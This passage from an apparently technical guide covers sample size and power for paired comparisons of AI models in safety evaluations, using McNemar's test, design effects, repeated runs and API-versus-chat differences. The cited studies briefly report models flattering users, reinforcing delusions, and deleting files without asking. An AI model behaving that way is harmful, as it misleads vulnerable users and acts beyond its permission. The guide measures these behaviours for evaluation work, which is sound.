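Connor's formula gives 96 prompts, but it is for the uncorrected chi-square test, which rejects more readily than the exact test. With 96 prompts, the exact test has a power of 0.773, and it first reaches 0.80 at 102 prompts.

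Other approximations give different results. *Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test* (1992), by John Lachin, compares several and finds that they differ mainly in the variance they assume when the difference is real. SAS offers Connor's formula and an earlier one by Miettinen from 1968. According to the SAS documentation, Miettinen's formula is slightly more accurate overall but can underestimate the required sample size. Kotawala uses a simpler formula, given later in this section.

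| Method | Prompts for 80% power | Power of the exact test with that many |
|---|---|---|
| Miettinen (1968) | 87 | 0.720 |
| Kotawala | 91 | 0.745 |
| Connor (1987) | 96 | 0.773 |
| Exact calculation | 102 | 0.803 |

The approximations are sound for the tests they describe. The mid-p test reaches 80% power at about 90 prompts, near the middle of their range. The error comes from planning with a formula for one test and then running another. Here the company loses between 3 and 8 percentage points of power that way, which it can recover by writing 6 to 15 more scenarios. Connor's answer is a good starting point for the search, and the exact calculation should determine the final number.

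### The same gap costs more when the arms disagree more

The discordance rate, which is how often the arms disagree, affects the required sample size as much as the gap does. The table uses Connor's formula with a target of 80% power. In the third column, the gap stays at 12 points and the discordance rate varies. The last column gives the **minimum detectable effect** of a 60-prompt evaluation, the smallest true gap it would detect with 80% power.

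| Discordance rate | Only A passes / only B passes, for a 12-point gap | Prompts needed for a 12-point gap | Minimum detectable effect with 60 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% / 0% | 63 | none |
| 18% | 15% / 3% | 96 | 15 points |
| 30% | 21% / 9% | 162 | 19 points |
| 50% | 31% / 19% | 271 | 25 points |

Detecting a 12-point gap takes more than four times as many prompts at 50% discordance as at 12%, because the extra discordant pairs add random variation to the observed gap. At 12% discordance, A wins every discordant pair, so power depends only on whether the sample contains enough of them. At 50%, A wins 31 prompts in 100 and loses 19, a split that chance could produce more easily.

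The first row has no minimum detectable effect because the gap can't exceed the discordance rate. Even if every discordant pair favoured A, the exact power with 60 prompts would be 0.74. With 60 prompts, the exact test can reach 80% power only if the discordance rate is at least about 13%, and at that rate every discordant pair has to favour the same arm, so 60 prompts can't reliably detect a gap smaller than about 13 points. At 18% discordance, the exact test's minimum is slightly above the 15 points in the table, since its power at a 15-point gap is 0.775.

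The number of questions needed depends heavily on how often two models disagree, even when the gap between their scores is nearly the same. Kotawala calculated sample sizes for neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 questions. The second- and third-placed models, both from the Calme family, differed by 1.73 points and disagreed on 3% of questions, so comparing them requires 778 questions. The fifth and sixth, Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, differed by 1.88 points but disagreed on 26%, so comparing them requires 5,787. Comparisons between two versions of one model will often be nearer the first case, and comparisons between models from different developers will often be nearer the second.

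Misjudging the discordance rate can make the planned sample too large or too small, depending on what else the plan holds fixed. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, a tool from an Indian veterinary research institute, works from the odds that a discordant pair favours one arm. Its notes call the discordance rate "the parameter most often guessed badly" and describe underestimating it as the safe mistake, because that inflates the sample. This reasoning is correct if the odds stay fixed. With 5-to-1 odds, a discordance rate of 30% means a 20-point gap, and Connor's formula gives a sample of 57 prompts.

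The same mistake leaves a company that wants to detect a particular gap with too few prompts. If it plans for a 12-point gap at 18% discordance and the true discordance rate is 30%, it will collect 96 prompts when it needs 162, and its power will be about 0.58. Most safety evaluations aim to detect a particular gap, because developers care how much more often a model misbehaves rather than about the odds among discordant pairs. They should therefore plan with a discordance rate at the high end of what seems plausible.

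Evaluators who know only the two pass rates can still find the range of possible answers. SAS converts pass rates into discordance using phi, the correlation between the two arms' marks on the same prompt:

P(only B passes) = p_B × (1 − p_A) − phi × √[p_A (1 − p_A) p_B (1 − p_B)]

With p_A = 0.92, p_B = 0.80 and phi = 0.31, this gives the company's 3%. If the arms' failures were independent, phi would be 0 and B alone would pass 6.4% of prompts. The discordance rate would then be 24.8%, and Connor's formula would give 133 prompts. Kotawala gives an upper bound on the correlation that two pass rates allow. For these two it is 0.59, so a phi of 0.8 is impossible. At the bound, B never passes a prompt that A fails, and the required sample falls to 63 prompts.

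The same arithmetic applies to evaluations of a few hundred items. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, studied methods that choose which frames of a long video to show a model before it answers a question. On 200 questions, one such method beat evenly spaced frames on 22 and lost on 15, a gap of 3.5 points with 18.5% of the questions discordant. Lin calculated a minimum detectable effect of 8.5 points for this comparison and between 8.3 and 10.4 points across four similar comparisons. The gains other researchers report from a few hundred questions are typically 1 to 5 points.

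Lin then ran the comparison on the full set of 900 questions, where the gap shrank to 1.2 points. In 20,000 random 200-question subsets of these results, the exact test gave p < 0.05 in only 2.8%, and the gap was reversed in 35.8%. The subsets come from one benchmark and one answering model, but Connor's formula also gives large sample sizes for small gaps. At 18.5% discordance, it requires about 580 questions for a 5-point gap and about 14,500 for a 1-point gap. When the gap is small, halving it roughly quadruples the required sample.

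### Kotawala's formula and how well it works

Kotawala's required sample size replaces both square roots in Connor's formula with a single variance:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / g²

Here σ² is the discordance rate minus the squared gap, as in the confidence interval formula. Kotawala computes it from the pass rates and their correlation, phi, which is equivalent to writing the covariance in Miller's formula as phi × √[p_A (1 − p_A) p_B (1 − p_B)].

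For the company, σ² = 0.1656 and the formula gives 91 prompts. Kotawala calls this the McNemar–Connor sample size, but it is five prompts fewer than the formula SAS attributes to Connor gives, because it uses the variance for a real gap in both the significance and power terms. The two formulas agree closely on leaderboards, where gaps are a few points and samples run to thousands.

Turned around, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect for a sample that already exists:

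minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × σ / √n

Kotawala uses the required sample size to judge published rankings, calling a ranking unresolved if the benchmark has fewer questions than the displayed gap would require. Among 40 pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 were unresolved, including all seven pairs with a gap of 2 points or less and four of the ten with a gap between 2 and 5 points. Every pair with a larger gap was resolved. Changing the assumed correlation by 0.10 in either direction moved the number of unresolved pairs to between 9 and 12.

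The HellaSwag comparison from the previous section, with p-values on either side of 0.05, is one of the unresolved pairs. Detecting its gap of 0.46 points with 80% power would take 20,255 questions, and the benchmark has 10,042. Any result exactly at the significance cut-off has about half the sample it needs for 80% power at the observed gap. If the true gap equalled the observed one, a repeat of the same evaluation would be significant about half the time.

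Kotawala is careful not to present this as a test of whether the ranking is true. Power calculated at the observed gap is only the p-value in another form, and for a single comparison the ratio of actual to required questions adds nothing to the p-value either. For the same reason, the company should not put the observed 9–2 split into the power formula after a non-significant result, get a figure near 50% and conclude that the evaluation was merely too small. Any borderline result would produce a similar figure. Power calculations are useful when the effect size comes from outside the data, for example from a decision about how much worse B would have to be before the company refused to release it.

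Kotawala checked the formula in two ways. The first was the 500-prompt simulations mentioned earlier, which covered pass rates of 50% to 90% and various degrees of correlation. Kotawala set the gap in each scenario so that the formula predicted 80% power, and ran each scenario 1,500 times. The exact test's median power was 76%, about 4 points below the predicted 80%, and the corrected chi-square test did no better. In the worst scenario, the exact test was 10.2 points away from 80%, compared with 5.9 for the mid-p test.

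The other check used real answers. Kotawala took three pairs of models with gaps of 6.3 to 10.1 points, resampled as many questions as the formula prescribed and ran McNemar's test, 1,000 times for each pair. The test rejected in 79.6% to 82.7% of runs. With 20% fewer questions, power fell to about 0.70, and with 20% more it rose to nearly 0.90. These results support the formula for the tests it approximates. They are weaker evidence for a safety evaluation with 60 prompts, where the exact test has a larger shortfall in power. Even at the 91 prompts that the formula prescribes for the company, the shortfall is 5.5 points.

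### How to lose half the sample in a calculator

Many evaluators use a general-purpose power calculator that handles only unpaired comparisons, then try to adjust the answer for pairing. Kotawala shows how this can go wrong in an example with pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30.

1. The calculator turns the two pass rates into Cohen's h, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions. For these rates h is about 0.10.
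2. It divides (1.96 + 0.84)² by h², which gives 736.
3. The user multiplies 736 by 1 − 0.30, a textbook adjustment for paired data, and gets 515.

The correct number is 1,028. The 736 accounts for the random variation of only one arm, but the gap between two arms includes the variation of both, so the answer needs another factor of two. An evaluation with 515 prompts would have a power of about 0.51 instead of 0.80. Kotawala proves that the shortcut gives almost half the correct number whenever the gap is small. Across the 40 leaderboard pairs, the median ratio of the shortcut's number to the correct one was 0.5002.

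According to Kotawala, Cohen's 1988 textbook formula, G\*Power's two-proportion test and R's `pwr.2p.test` lead to 515, while the Python library statsmodels returns 1,471, which leads to 1,030. The exact attribution is open to doubt, because the usual formula for two separate arms already includes the factor of two, as does the power calculation inside `pwr.2p.test`. The 736 is the number of prompts needed to compare a single arm with a fixed, known pass rate. Kotawala treats the problem as a user's mistake, not a software fault, and doesn't claim to know how often it occurs in published work.

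To find out whether a calculator's results need doubling, the evaluator can enter 65% and 60% with 80% power and a two-sided 5% level. If the calculator returns about 1,471 per arm, multiplying its results by one minus the correlation is a fair approximation. If it returns 736, its results need doubling first. A tool made for paired data is safer because it doesn't need the adjustment.

### Software that computes exact power

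Several packages compute the exact power directly. They all need the same two facts about the assumed effect but take them in different forms, so it is easy to enter a correct value for the wrong parameter.

| Tool | Inputs for the company's case | Finds the number of prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| SAS, `PAIREDFREQ` | discordant proportions 0.03 and 0.15, pairs 60 | not with the exact method |
| R, `pwrss` | `prob10 = 0.15`, `prob01 = 0.03`, and either the pairs or the power | yes |
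| R, `exact2x2` | `pb = 0.15`, `pc = 0.03`, `npairs = 60` | no, returns power |
| R, `MESS` | `paid = 0.03`, `psi = 5`, `method = "exact"` | yes |
| R, `desmon` | `pdisc = 0.18`, `delta = 0.12`, `n = 60` | no, returns power |
| G\*Power 3.1 | odds ratio 5, proportion of discordant pairs 0.18 | yes |

SAS accepts the most forms of input, including two pass rates with a correlation. Its exact method computes power for a given number of pairs but does not solve for the number needed. The user has to request power for a range of pair counts and read off the answer, which is better practice anyway.

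The R function in `pwrss` solves for either power or the number of prompts, and uses the exact method by default. Its manual page, *Power Analysis for McNemar's Exact Test (Paired Proportions)*, reports that the developers checked it against G\*Power and PASS, a commercial sample-size program. The function in `MESS` takes the smaller of the two discordant probabilities and the ratio between them. R Documentation's *Power Calculations for Exact and Asymptotic McNemar Test* lists the normal approximation first among its methods, so a user who doesn't specify `exact` gets an approximate answer. *Calculate Power for McNemar's Test* describes the function in `desmon`, which takes the discordance rate and the gap. Its significance level is one-sided and defaults to 0.025, so changing it to 0.05 gives the power of a more lenient test.

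The G\*Power 3.1 manual (2017) lists McNemar's test under its exact procedures, as an inequality between two dependent proportions, separate from the two-proportion test in Kotawala's comparison. *Paired Samples Proportions*, the documentation for the power calculator PAMLj, defines the calculator's inputs as the odds ratio, which is the larger discordant probability divided by the smaller, and the sum of the two probabilities. Its worked example has discordant probabilities of 32% and 8% and a target of 90% power. The answer of 69 pairs comes from Connor's formula, so an evaluator who planned to run the exact test would need to check it with one of the exact tools.

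Anyone who implements the pseudocode should check it against a known result, such as the power of 0.569 that the `exact2x2` documentation on R-universe gives for 100 pairs with discordant probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. This example has a 20-point gap, much larger than the company's, and 100 prompts rather than 60, but its power is only slightly higher because the arms disagree on 80% of the pairs.

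## Repeated runs, related prompts and what counts as one observation

The company needs 102 prompts for 80% power. Writing new scenarios takes staff time, whereas rerunning an existing one takes only computing time. The company might send its 60 prompts through all four interface variants and run each combination five times. That gives 1,200 pairs of responses from A and B, but the company can't count them as 1,200 prompts in the exact test.

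Suppose all 20 pairs from each prompt came out the same as the first. The 9-to-2 split would become 180 to 40, and the exact p-value would fall from 0.065 to below 10^−20, although the company would know nothing more about how B handles other deletion requests. The 20 identical pairs from each prompt should therefore count as one observation. Real repeats are rarely all identical, but they still aren't independent observations.

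### The design effect

Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. Here, each prompt's pairs of responses form a cluster. Each pair scores +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if the arms agree, so the average score is the gap. The **intra-cluster correlation** is the correlation between two scores from the same prompt. It is 1 if every pair from a prompt has the same score, and 0 if knowing one pair's score doesn't help predict another's.

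The correlation determines how much precision the repeats add. We write σ² for the variance of one score, m for the number of pairs per prompt and ρ for the correlation.

1. The variance of the sum of a prompt's m scores is their m variances plus the covariances between them: mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ².
2. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the prompt's average score: (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].
3. Independent scores would give σ²/m, so the correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

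This multiplier is the **design effect**. Dividing the number of pairs by it gives the number of independent prompts, each run once, that would give the same precision.

| Correlation | Design effect with 4 pairs per prompt | 240 pairs are worth | Design effect with 20 pairs per prompt | 1,200 pairs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 185 | 2.9 | 414 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 96 | 10.5 | 114 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 65 | 18.1 | 66 |

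At a correlation of 0.9, the company would collect 1,200 pairs and get the same precision as 66 prompts with one pair each. Adding more pairs per prompt can never give 60 prompts more precision than 60/ρ independent pairs, which is 120 at a correlation of 0.5. The figures for 20 pairs per prompt are rough because they assume that all of a prompt's scores are equally correlated, whereas two runs through the same interface variant are probably more alike than runs through different ones.

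Correlations this high do occur. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) compared two ways of giving a model feedback on code. Seven models each edited 36 flawed scripts 13 times under each condition, which gave 468 pairs per model. The correlation ranged from 0.11 to 0.95 depending on the model and the outcome, so the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. For the correctness of one Qwen model's edits, the 468 pairs were equivalent to about 38 independent pairs, hardly more than the number of scripts. For a Llama model, they were equivalent to about 195.

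Lamberti planned the study using a power calculation that treated pairs as independent. The recommended number was two runs per script, and Lamberti ran 13. The planned power did not apply, and Lamberti concludes that only more tasks would have raised the study's power.

### Identical models that disagree

Repeated runs of the same prompt can differ because language models usually choose each word at random from a set of likely ones. Suppose two identical models each pass a prompt with probability 0.8. The chance that only the first passes is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the chance that only the second passes is the same, so they disagree 32% of the time. On 60 such prompts, the two identical models would produce about 19 discordant pairs on average.

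This noise lowers the exact test's power but doesn't raise its false-alarm rate. For a 12-point gap, Connor's formula gives 172 prompts at 32% discordance, compared with 96 at 18%.

Noise comes from prompts that the model passes on some runs and fails on others. It is greatest for prompts with a pass probability of 0.5, where two runs give different results half the time. The average pass rate doesn't determine the amount of noise. For example, a model that always passes the same 80% of prompts and always fails the rest has no noise. The company can measure noise by running A twice on the same prompts and counting those where the two results differ.

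Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' results vary between identical runs. They tested three models in two agent frameworks, each at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software bugs. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, and the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points.

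That figure is small because it is an average over 500 tasks. If the tasks vary independently, two runs of the same agent disagree on roughly 22% of them. With that much noise per prompt, the gap between two identical models on 60 prompts would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, half the difference the company hopes to detect. A single reply to a deletion request may well be less noisy, because coding tasks take many steps.

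A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature zero, which should in theory make it repeatable, because the software that runs models introduces small numerical differences. These differences caused one agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study to score between 19.8% and 25.2% over ten runs at that setting. Two runs on one task produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then differed by a phrase. One run fixed the bug, and the other put its change in the wrong place.

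Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn noise that repeated runs would average out into differences between prompts, which repeated runs can't remove. Suppose pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and at zero temperature every prompt with a probability above 0.5 always passes and every other prompt always fails. The variance between prompts then triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The company's users will run the model at its normal temperature.

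### What more runs buy and what only more prompts buy

Miller's sample-size formula separates the two sources of error. With n prompts and K runs per arm on each, the variance of the measured gap is

[ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²) / K] / n

ω² is the variance of the true gap across prompts, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the run-to-run variances of the two arms. More runs per prompt shrink only the run-to-run term, while more prompts shrink both terms.

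In Miller's example, an evaluation has 198 questions and a lot of run-to-run noise. Going from one run to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to 7.5, and unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6. Detecting a 3-point gap in the same example would take 969 questions even with no run-to-run noise.

The table applies the design effect to the company's plan, a 12-point gap at 18% discordance. It starts from the 91 prompts that Kotawala's formula gives for a single run and assumes the evaluator compares average pass rates.

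| Correlation between runs | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91 | 50 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 68 | 55 | 48 | 46 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 86 | 84 | 82 | 82 |

The smallest entries are too optimistic, because the formula relies on a normal approximation that is unreliable with so few prompts. Even so, repeats help a great deal if a model's behaviour varies mostly from run to run, and hardly at all if it varies mostly from prompt to prompt.

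Repeats are also an inefficient way to gain precision when most of the spending goes on running the model. At a correlation of 0.5, the company could get about the same precision from 91 prompts run once or 55 prompts run five times, but the second design needs 275 responses per arm instead of 91. For a fixed number of responses, using a different prompt for each one is the most precise design whenever the correlation is above zero. Repeats make sense when good scenarios are scarce, or when the company wants to know how consistently a model handles a particular scenario.

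### Three ways to analyse the repeats

An evaluator who has several runs per prompt must reduce them to one result per prompt before testing.

| Option | What each prompt contributes | Test | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | pass or fail on a run chosen in advance | exact test | how often each arm passes on a single attempt |
| Majority vote | pass if more than half the runs pass | exact test | how often each arm usually passes |
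| Pass rates | A's pass rate minus B's | sign-flip test | average pass rates over all runs |

The first option is the simplest, and the only one available if the company runs each prompt once. With five runs per prompt, it wastes four, and the evaluator has to choose beforehand which one to keep.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces noise. If two identical models each pass with probability 0.8, their five-run votes disagree 11% of the time, compared with 32% for single runs. But voting also changes what is measured, because a model that deletes files without asking in two of five runs still passes. If A asks 95% of the time on every prompt and B asks 80% of the time, voting shrinks the gap from 15 points to about 6. Near a pass probability of 50%, voting exaggerates differences. Safety pass rates are usually well above that, so majority voting tends to hide the differences the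 evaluator is looking for.

The third option keeps all the runs. Suppose the company runs each of its 60 prompts five times through the plain API, and the arms have the same number of passing runs on all but seven prompts.

| Prompt | A's passes out of 5 | B's passes out of 5 | Difference | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | +5 | only A passes |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | +4 | only A passes |
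| 3 | 5 | 2 | +3 | only A passes |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | +3 | only A passes |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 | both pass |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | +1 | both pass |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | −1 | both pass |

The differences add up to 17 runs out of 300, a gap of 5.7 percentage points. The **sign-flip test** calculates how often chance would produce a total at least this large if the labels A and B meant nothing. Swapping the labels on a prompt changes the sign of its whole difference, so under the null hypothesis +5 and −5 are equally likely.

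1. Seven non-zero differences have 2^7 = 128 equally likely patterns of signs.
2. The total is 19 if every sign is positive, and 17 if one of the two single-run differences is negative. That makes three patterns with a total of 17 or more.
3. Three more patterns give −17 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 6/128 = 0.047.

The majority votes give a 4-to-0 split and a p-value of 0.125. Pooling all 300 pairs of runs as if they were separate prompts gives a p-value below 0.001, which overstates the evidence.

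Listing every pattern is impractical with many differences, so a program usually draws them at random:

```
function sign_flip_test(differences, draws):
    observed = abs(sum(differences))
    count = 1
    repeat draws times:
        flipped = each difference times a random +1 or -1
        if abs(sum(flipped)) >= observed:
            count = count + 1
    return count / (draws + 1)
```

Lamberti averaged the 13 runs for each script before applying the sign-flip test, using every possible sign pattern for up to 20 scripts and 100,000 random patterns for all 36. With one run per prompt, every difference is +1, −1 or 0, and the sign-flip test gives the same p-value as the exact binomial test. It therefore also needs at least six non-zero differences to reach p < 0.05. Each of Lamberti's size groups had six scripts, so the p-value within a group could never be lower than 0.031, however many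 times the models ran.

Flipping the sign for a whole prompt keeps its runs together, so their correlation can't distort the result. The same approach works when the responses come from several interface variants. With repeated runs, the test is exact only if the null hypothesis is that the arms behave alike on each prompt. If the null hypothesis is only that the arms have equal average pass rates, the test is an approximation, because B could fail badly on a few prompts and do slightly better on many others.

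In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents that operate a desktop computer three times on each task. They used McNemar's test to compare whether an agent passed all three runs, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the number of passes. The Wilcoxon test resembles the sign-flip test but replaces each difference with its rank in order of size. When the researchers made the task instructions clearer, Kimi 2.5 improved significantly only on the number of passes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved significantly only on passing all three runs. The plan should therefore name one of the two tests as the main test.

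### These prompts, or prompts of this kind

The right test also depends on what the company wants to claim. If the claim is only that B is less careful than A on these 60 prompts, the only uncertainty comes from the models' random output. Extending the claim to deletion requests in general, including ones the company hasn't written, adds uncertainty from the choice of scenarios, which more runs can't remove.

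For the first claim, the evaluator can shuffle individual runs by randomly splitting each prompt's ten responses into two groups of five. If each of the 53 prompts with equal counts either passed every run or failed every run, shuffling the example's data gives a p-value far below 0.001. The company could then be almost certain that the models differ on its own list. The sign-flip p-value of 0.047 is much weaker evidence about deletion requests in general, because it depends on only seven prompts.

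In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulate an agent on 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The overall pass rate is 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points as an estimate for tasks of this kind and about 2 points as an estimate for these 20 tasks. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives 2.5 points, which is wrong for both purposes. They drew the simulated tasks at random from a population, and they warn that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks.

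Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at their median level of noise, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. The calculation uses only the spread between runs on the same 500 tasks, so the repeated runs can establish that one agent is better on SWE-Bench-Verified, but not how the agents would compare on other bugs.

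### Prompts that are related to each other

Different prompts can also form clusters, for example when they reword the same scenario. If the company's 60 prompts were 20 scenarios in three wordings each, a correlation of 0.5 within scenarios would give a design effect of 2, and the 60 prompts would provide as much information as 30 independent ones.

The advice to account for this in language-model evaluations goes back to Miller, who borrowed the method from the social sciences. Miller's clustered standard error for the gap uses d for a prompt's difference between the arms and d̄ for the average difference:

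standard error = (1/n) × √[sum over clusters of (sum of d − d̄ within the cluster)²]

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster and then squares each sum. Related prompts tend to deviate in the same direction, which makes the sums large, while unrelated deviations partly cancel. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below gives the design effect, which is the square of the ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error.

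| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems in several languages | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 1.2 |

DROP has about 16 questions on each passage, and its 9,622 questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Anthropic warns in its summary of Miller's work that ignoring such clusters can lead researchers to find a difference between models when there is none.

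*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that implements this advice for clustered and paired analysis of evaluation results. The paper attributes the threefold increase to repeated sampling of the same item, but in Miller's data the increase comes from different questions about the same passage.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object to error bars based on the normal approximation, which Miller recommends, in evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. They accept the method for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but find that it usually greatly understates the uncertainty on small ones. The same concern applies to the clustered formula, which needs many clusters. With 20 scenarios in three wordings each, the company would do better to average the differences across wordings within each scenario and run a sign-flip test on the 20 averages.

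Independent scenarios can be hard to identify. Lamberti found that all 36 scripts were different, but they came from shared templates, and only 26 of the 129 feedback comments were distinct. Lamberti therefore limits the conclusions to tasks that these templates could generate.

Kotawala applied the design effect to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, using the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. Accounting for clustering raised the number of gaps between neighbouring models that were unresolved at 80% power from four of nine to six. The fourth- and fifth-placed models are 6.6 points apart, and resolving that gap would take only 432 questions if they were independent. The correlation within subjects was just 0.036, but each subject has about 859 questions, so the design effect was 31.5. This raised the required number to 13,621, more than the benchmark's 12,032 questions. Much of the gap between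 the two models came from particular subjects.

Fourteen clusters are few, so Kotawala resampled the subjects 1,000 times. Five or six gaps were unresolved in 999 of the samples. The result depends more on how the analyst defines a cluster. Splitting each subject in half left five gaps unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved. Random groups, which should make no difference, returned the count to four. The difficulty groups are the least natural, because Kotawala formed them from the ten models' answers.

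The subject correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, which is appropriate for a reader who wants to know which model is better at subjects in general. A reader interested only in these 14, in the benchmark's proportions, doesn't need the correction. The company likewise has to choose whether to generalise beyond its scenario families, and it should define those families before it sees any responses.

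## How much behaviour differs between interfaces

The company's plan for 102 prompts covers only the plain API, but its customers will also use B in a chat application and as a file-handling agent. The effect of these other interfaces on the plan depends on how far pass rates move between interfaces and whether they move equally for A and B. If A and B both lose five points in the chat application, the gap between them stays the same, but if only B does, a plain API test underestimates the gap there.

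### API against chat application

The most complete measurements come from the Stanford University audit by Wang and colleagues, which supplied the 3.4-point average quoted earlier. Between March and May 2026, they tested seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude, and Gemini 3 Flash in a fast and a thinking mode. They sent each system the same prompts through its API and its chat website, repeating each prompt five times on each interface. The prompts came from six general-ability benchmarks, which they cut to 858 items, and three benchmarks that test social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy (a model's tendency to side with the user).

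They controlled for other possible causes of a difference. Every prompt went into a fresh chat with memory and personalisation switched off. They also disabled tools, except for Gemini's web search, which could not be turned off, so they told the model not to use it. For each item, their software waited until every session was ready and then submitted the prompts within seconds of each other, so an update was unlikely to reach one interface before the other. They stripped the formatting from the chat replies and graded both sets with the same program. Human checkers agreed with 98.7% of the 1,280 grades they reviewed.

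All seven systems scored higher through the API, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). The average difference was 3.4 points (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6). API scores were higher in 52 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, lower in seven and equal in four.

The average is a poor guide to any one behaviour. The two interfaces scored 99.0% and 98.6% on a set of school science questions, but 79.1% and 67.2% on the sycophancy test. That test uses pairs of forum posts that describe the same dispute from opposite sides, with each poster asking whether they were in the wrong. A model fails if it tells both posters that they were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of the pairs through the API and 44.2% through the chat application, a drop of 28.4 points and the largest in the audit. The results of the company's own test will probably be more like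 those of the sycophancy test than those of the science questions, since both tests concern how a model handles a user who wants something.

Chat answers also varied more from run to run. Two runs of the same item got the same mark 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the chat application. If both of the company's arms became that much noisier, the discordance rate would rise from 18% to about 20%, and Connor's formula would give 108 prompts instead of 96. In one case, two chat runs of GPT 5.4 Thinking agreed on only 77.5% of items in WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to.

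Wang and colleagues tested whether the hidden system prompts in chat applications could explain the differences by adding publicly circulated copies of them to the API requests for five of the systems. Agreement between runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat figure, but the accuracy difference remained. They report that its average size was 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. The averages they publish for each combination of system and benchmark give smaller differences, 3.8 and 4.2 points, but also show no improvement. The copied prompts moved some scores in the wrong direction and others too far.

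| System and test | API | API with copied system prompt | Chat application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, sycophancy | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, sycophancy | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0% | 92.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |

The copies may be incomplete or out of date, so a company that has the real prompt could do better. Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting did not significantly change accuracy in any of eight trials. An evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves in a chat application therefore has to test it there.

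The audit's main weakness is that nobody outside the providers knows which checkpoint (the saved version of a model's weights) answers in the chat application. Wang and colleagues matched models by name and documentation, so some of the 3.4 points could come from differences between models. They also used one subscription tier per provider and standard test questions instead of natural conversations. They turned the tools off, which left out much of what a chat application adds in everyday use. A developer testing its own product can avoid the first problem by checking its records of which version answered.

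### Direction and date

Models don't always behave better through the API than in the chat application. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in conversations with a user, played by another model, who drifts into conspiracy theories or mania. The study ran each of 14 opening messages through the API and the chat application for both models, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants marked harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion or flattering the user, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table gives the average total per turn, with standard errors in brackets.

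| | Harmful, API | Harmful, chat | Helpful, API | Helpful, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 12.7 (1.5) | 7.4 (1.3) | 0.3 (0.1) | 2.4 (0.7) |
| ChatGPT-5 | 2.0 (0.7) | 2.3 (0.4) | 5.1 (0.8) | 3.2 (0.7) |

ChatGPT-4o did much worse through the API, even though OpenAI offered that endpoint as the model used in the chat application. ChatGPT-5 did better through the API, but its difference in harmful behaviour is smaller than the standard errors. Each cell has only fourteen conversations, and the two assistants' marks for individual turns correlated at only 0.41. Only the opening message was identical across interfaces, because the simulated user replied to whatever the model had just written.

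Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results with an earlier project's results from August, using the same 14 openings and the same grader model. In August, the ChatGPT-5 endpoint produced about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had reversed. A company that tested the API in August and the chat application in October would have attributed the change to the interface.

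### Two notations for the same actions

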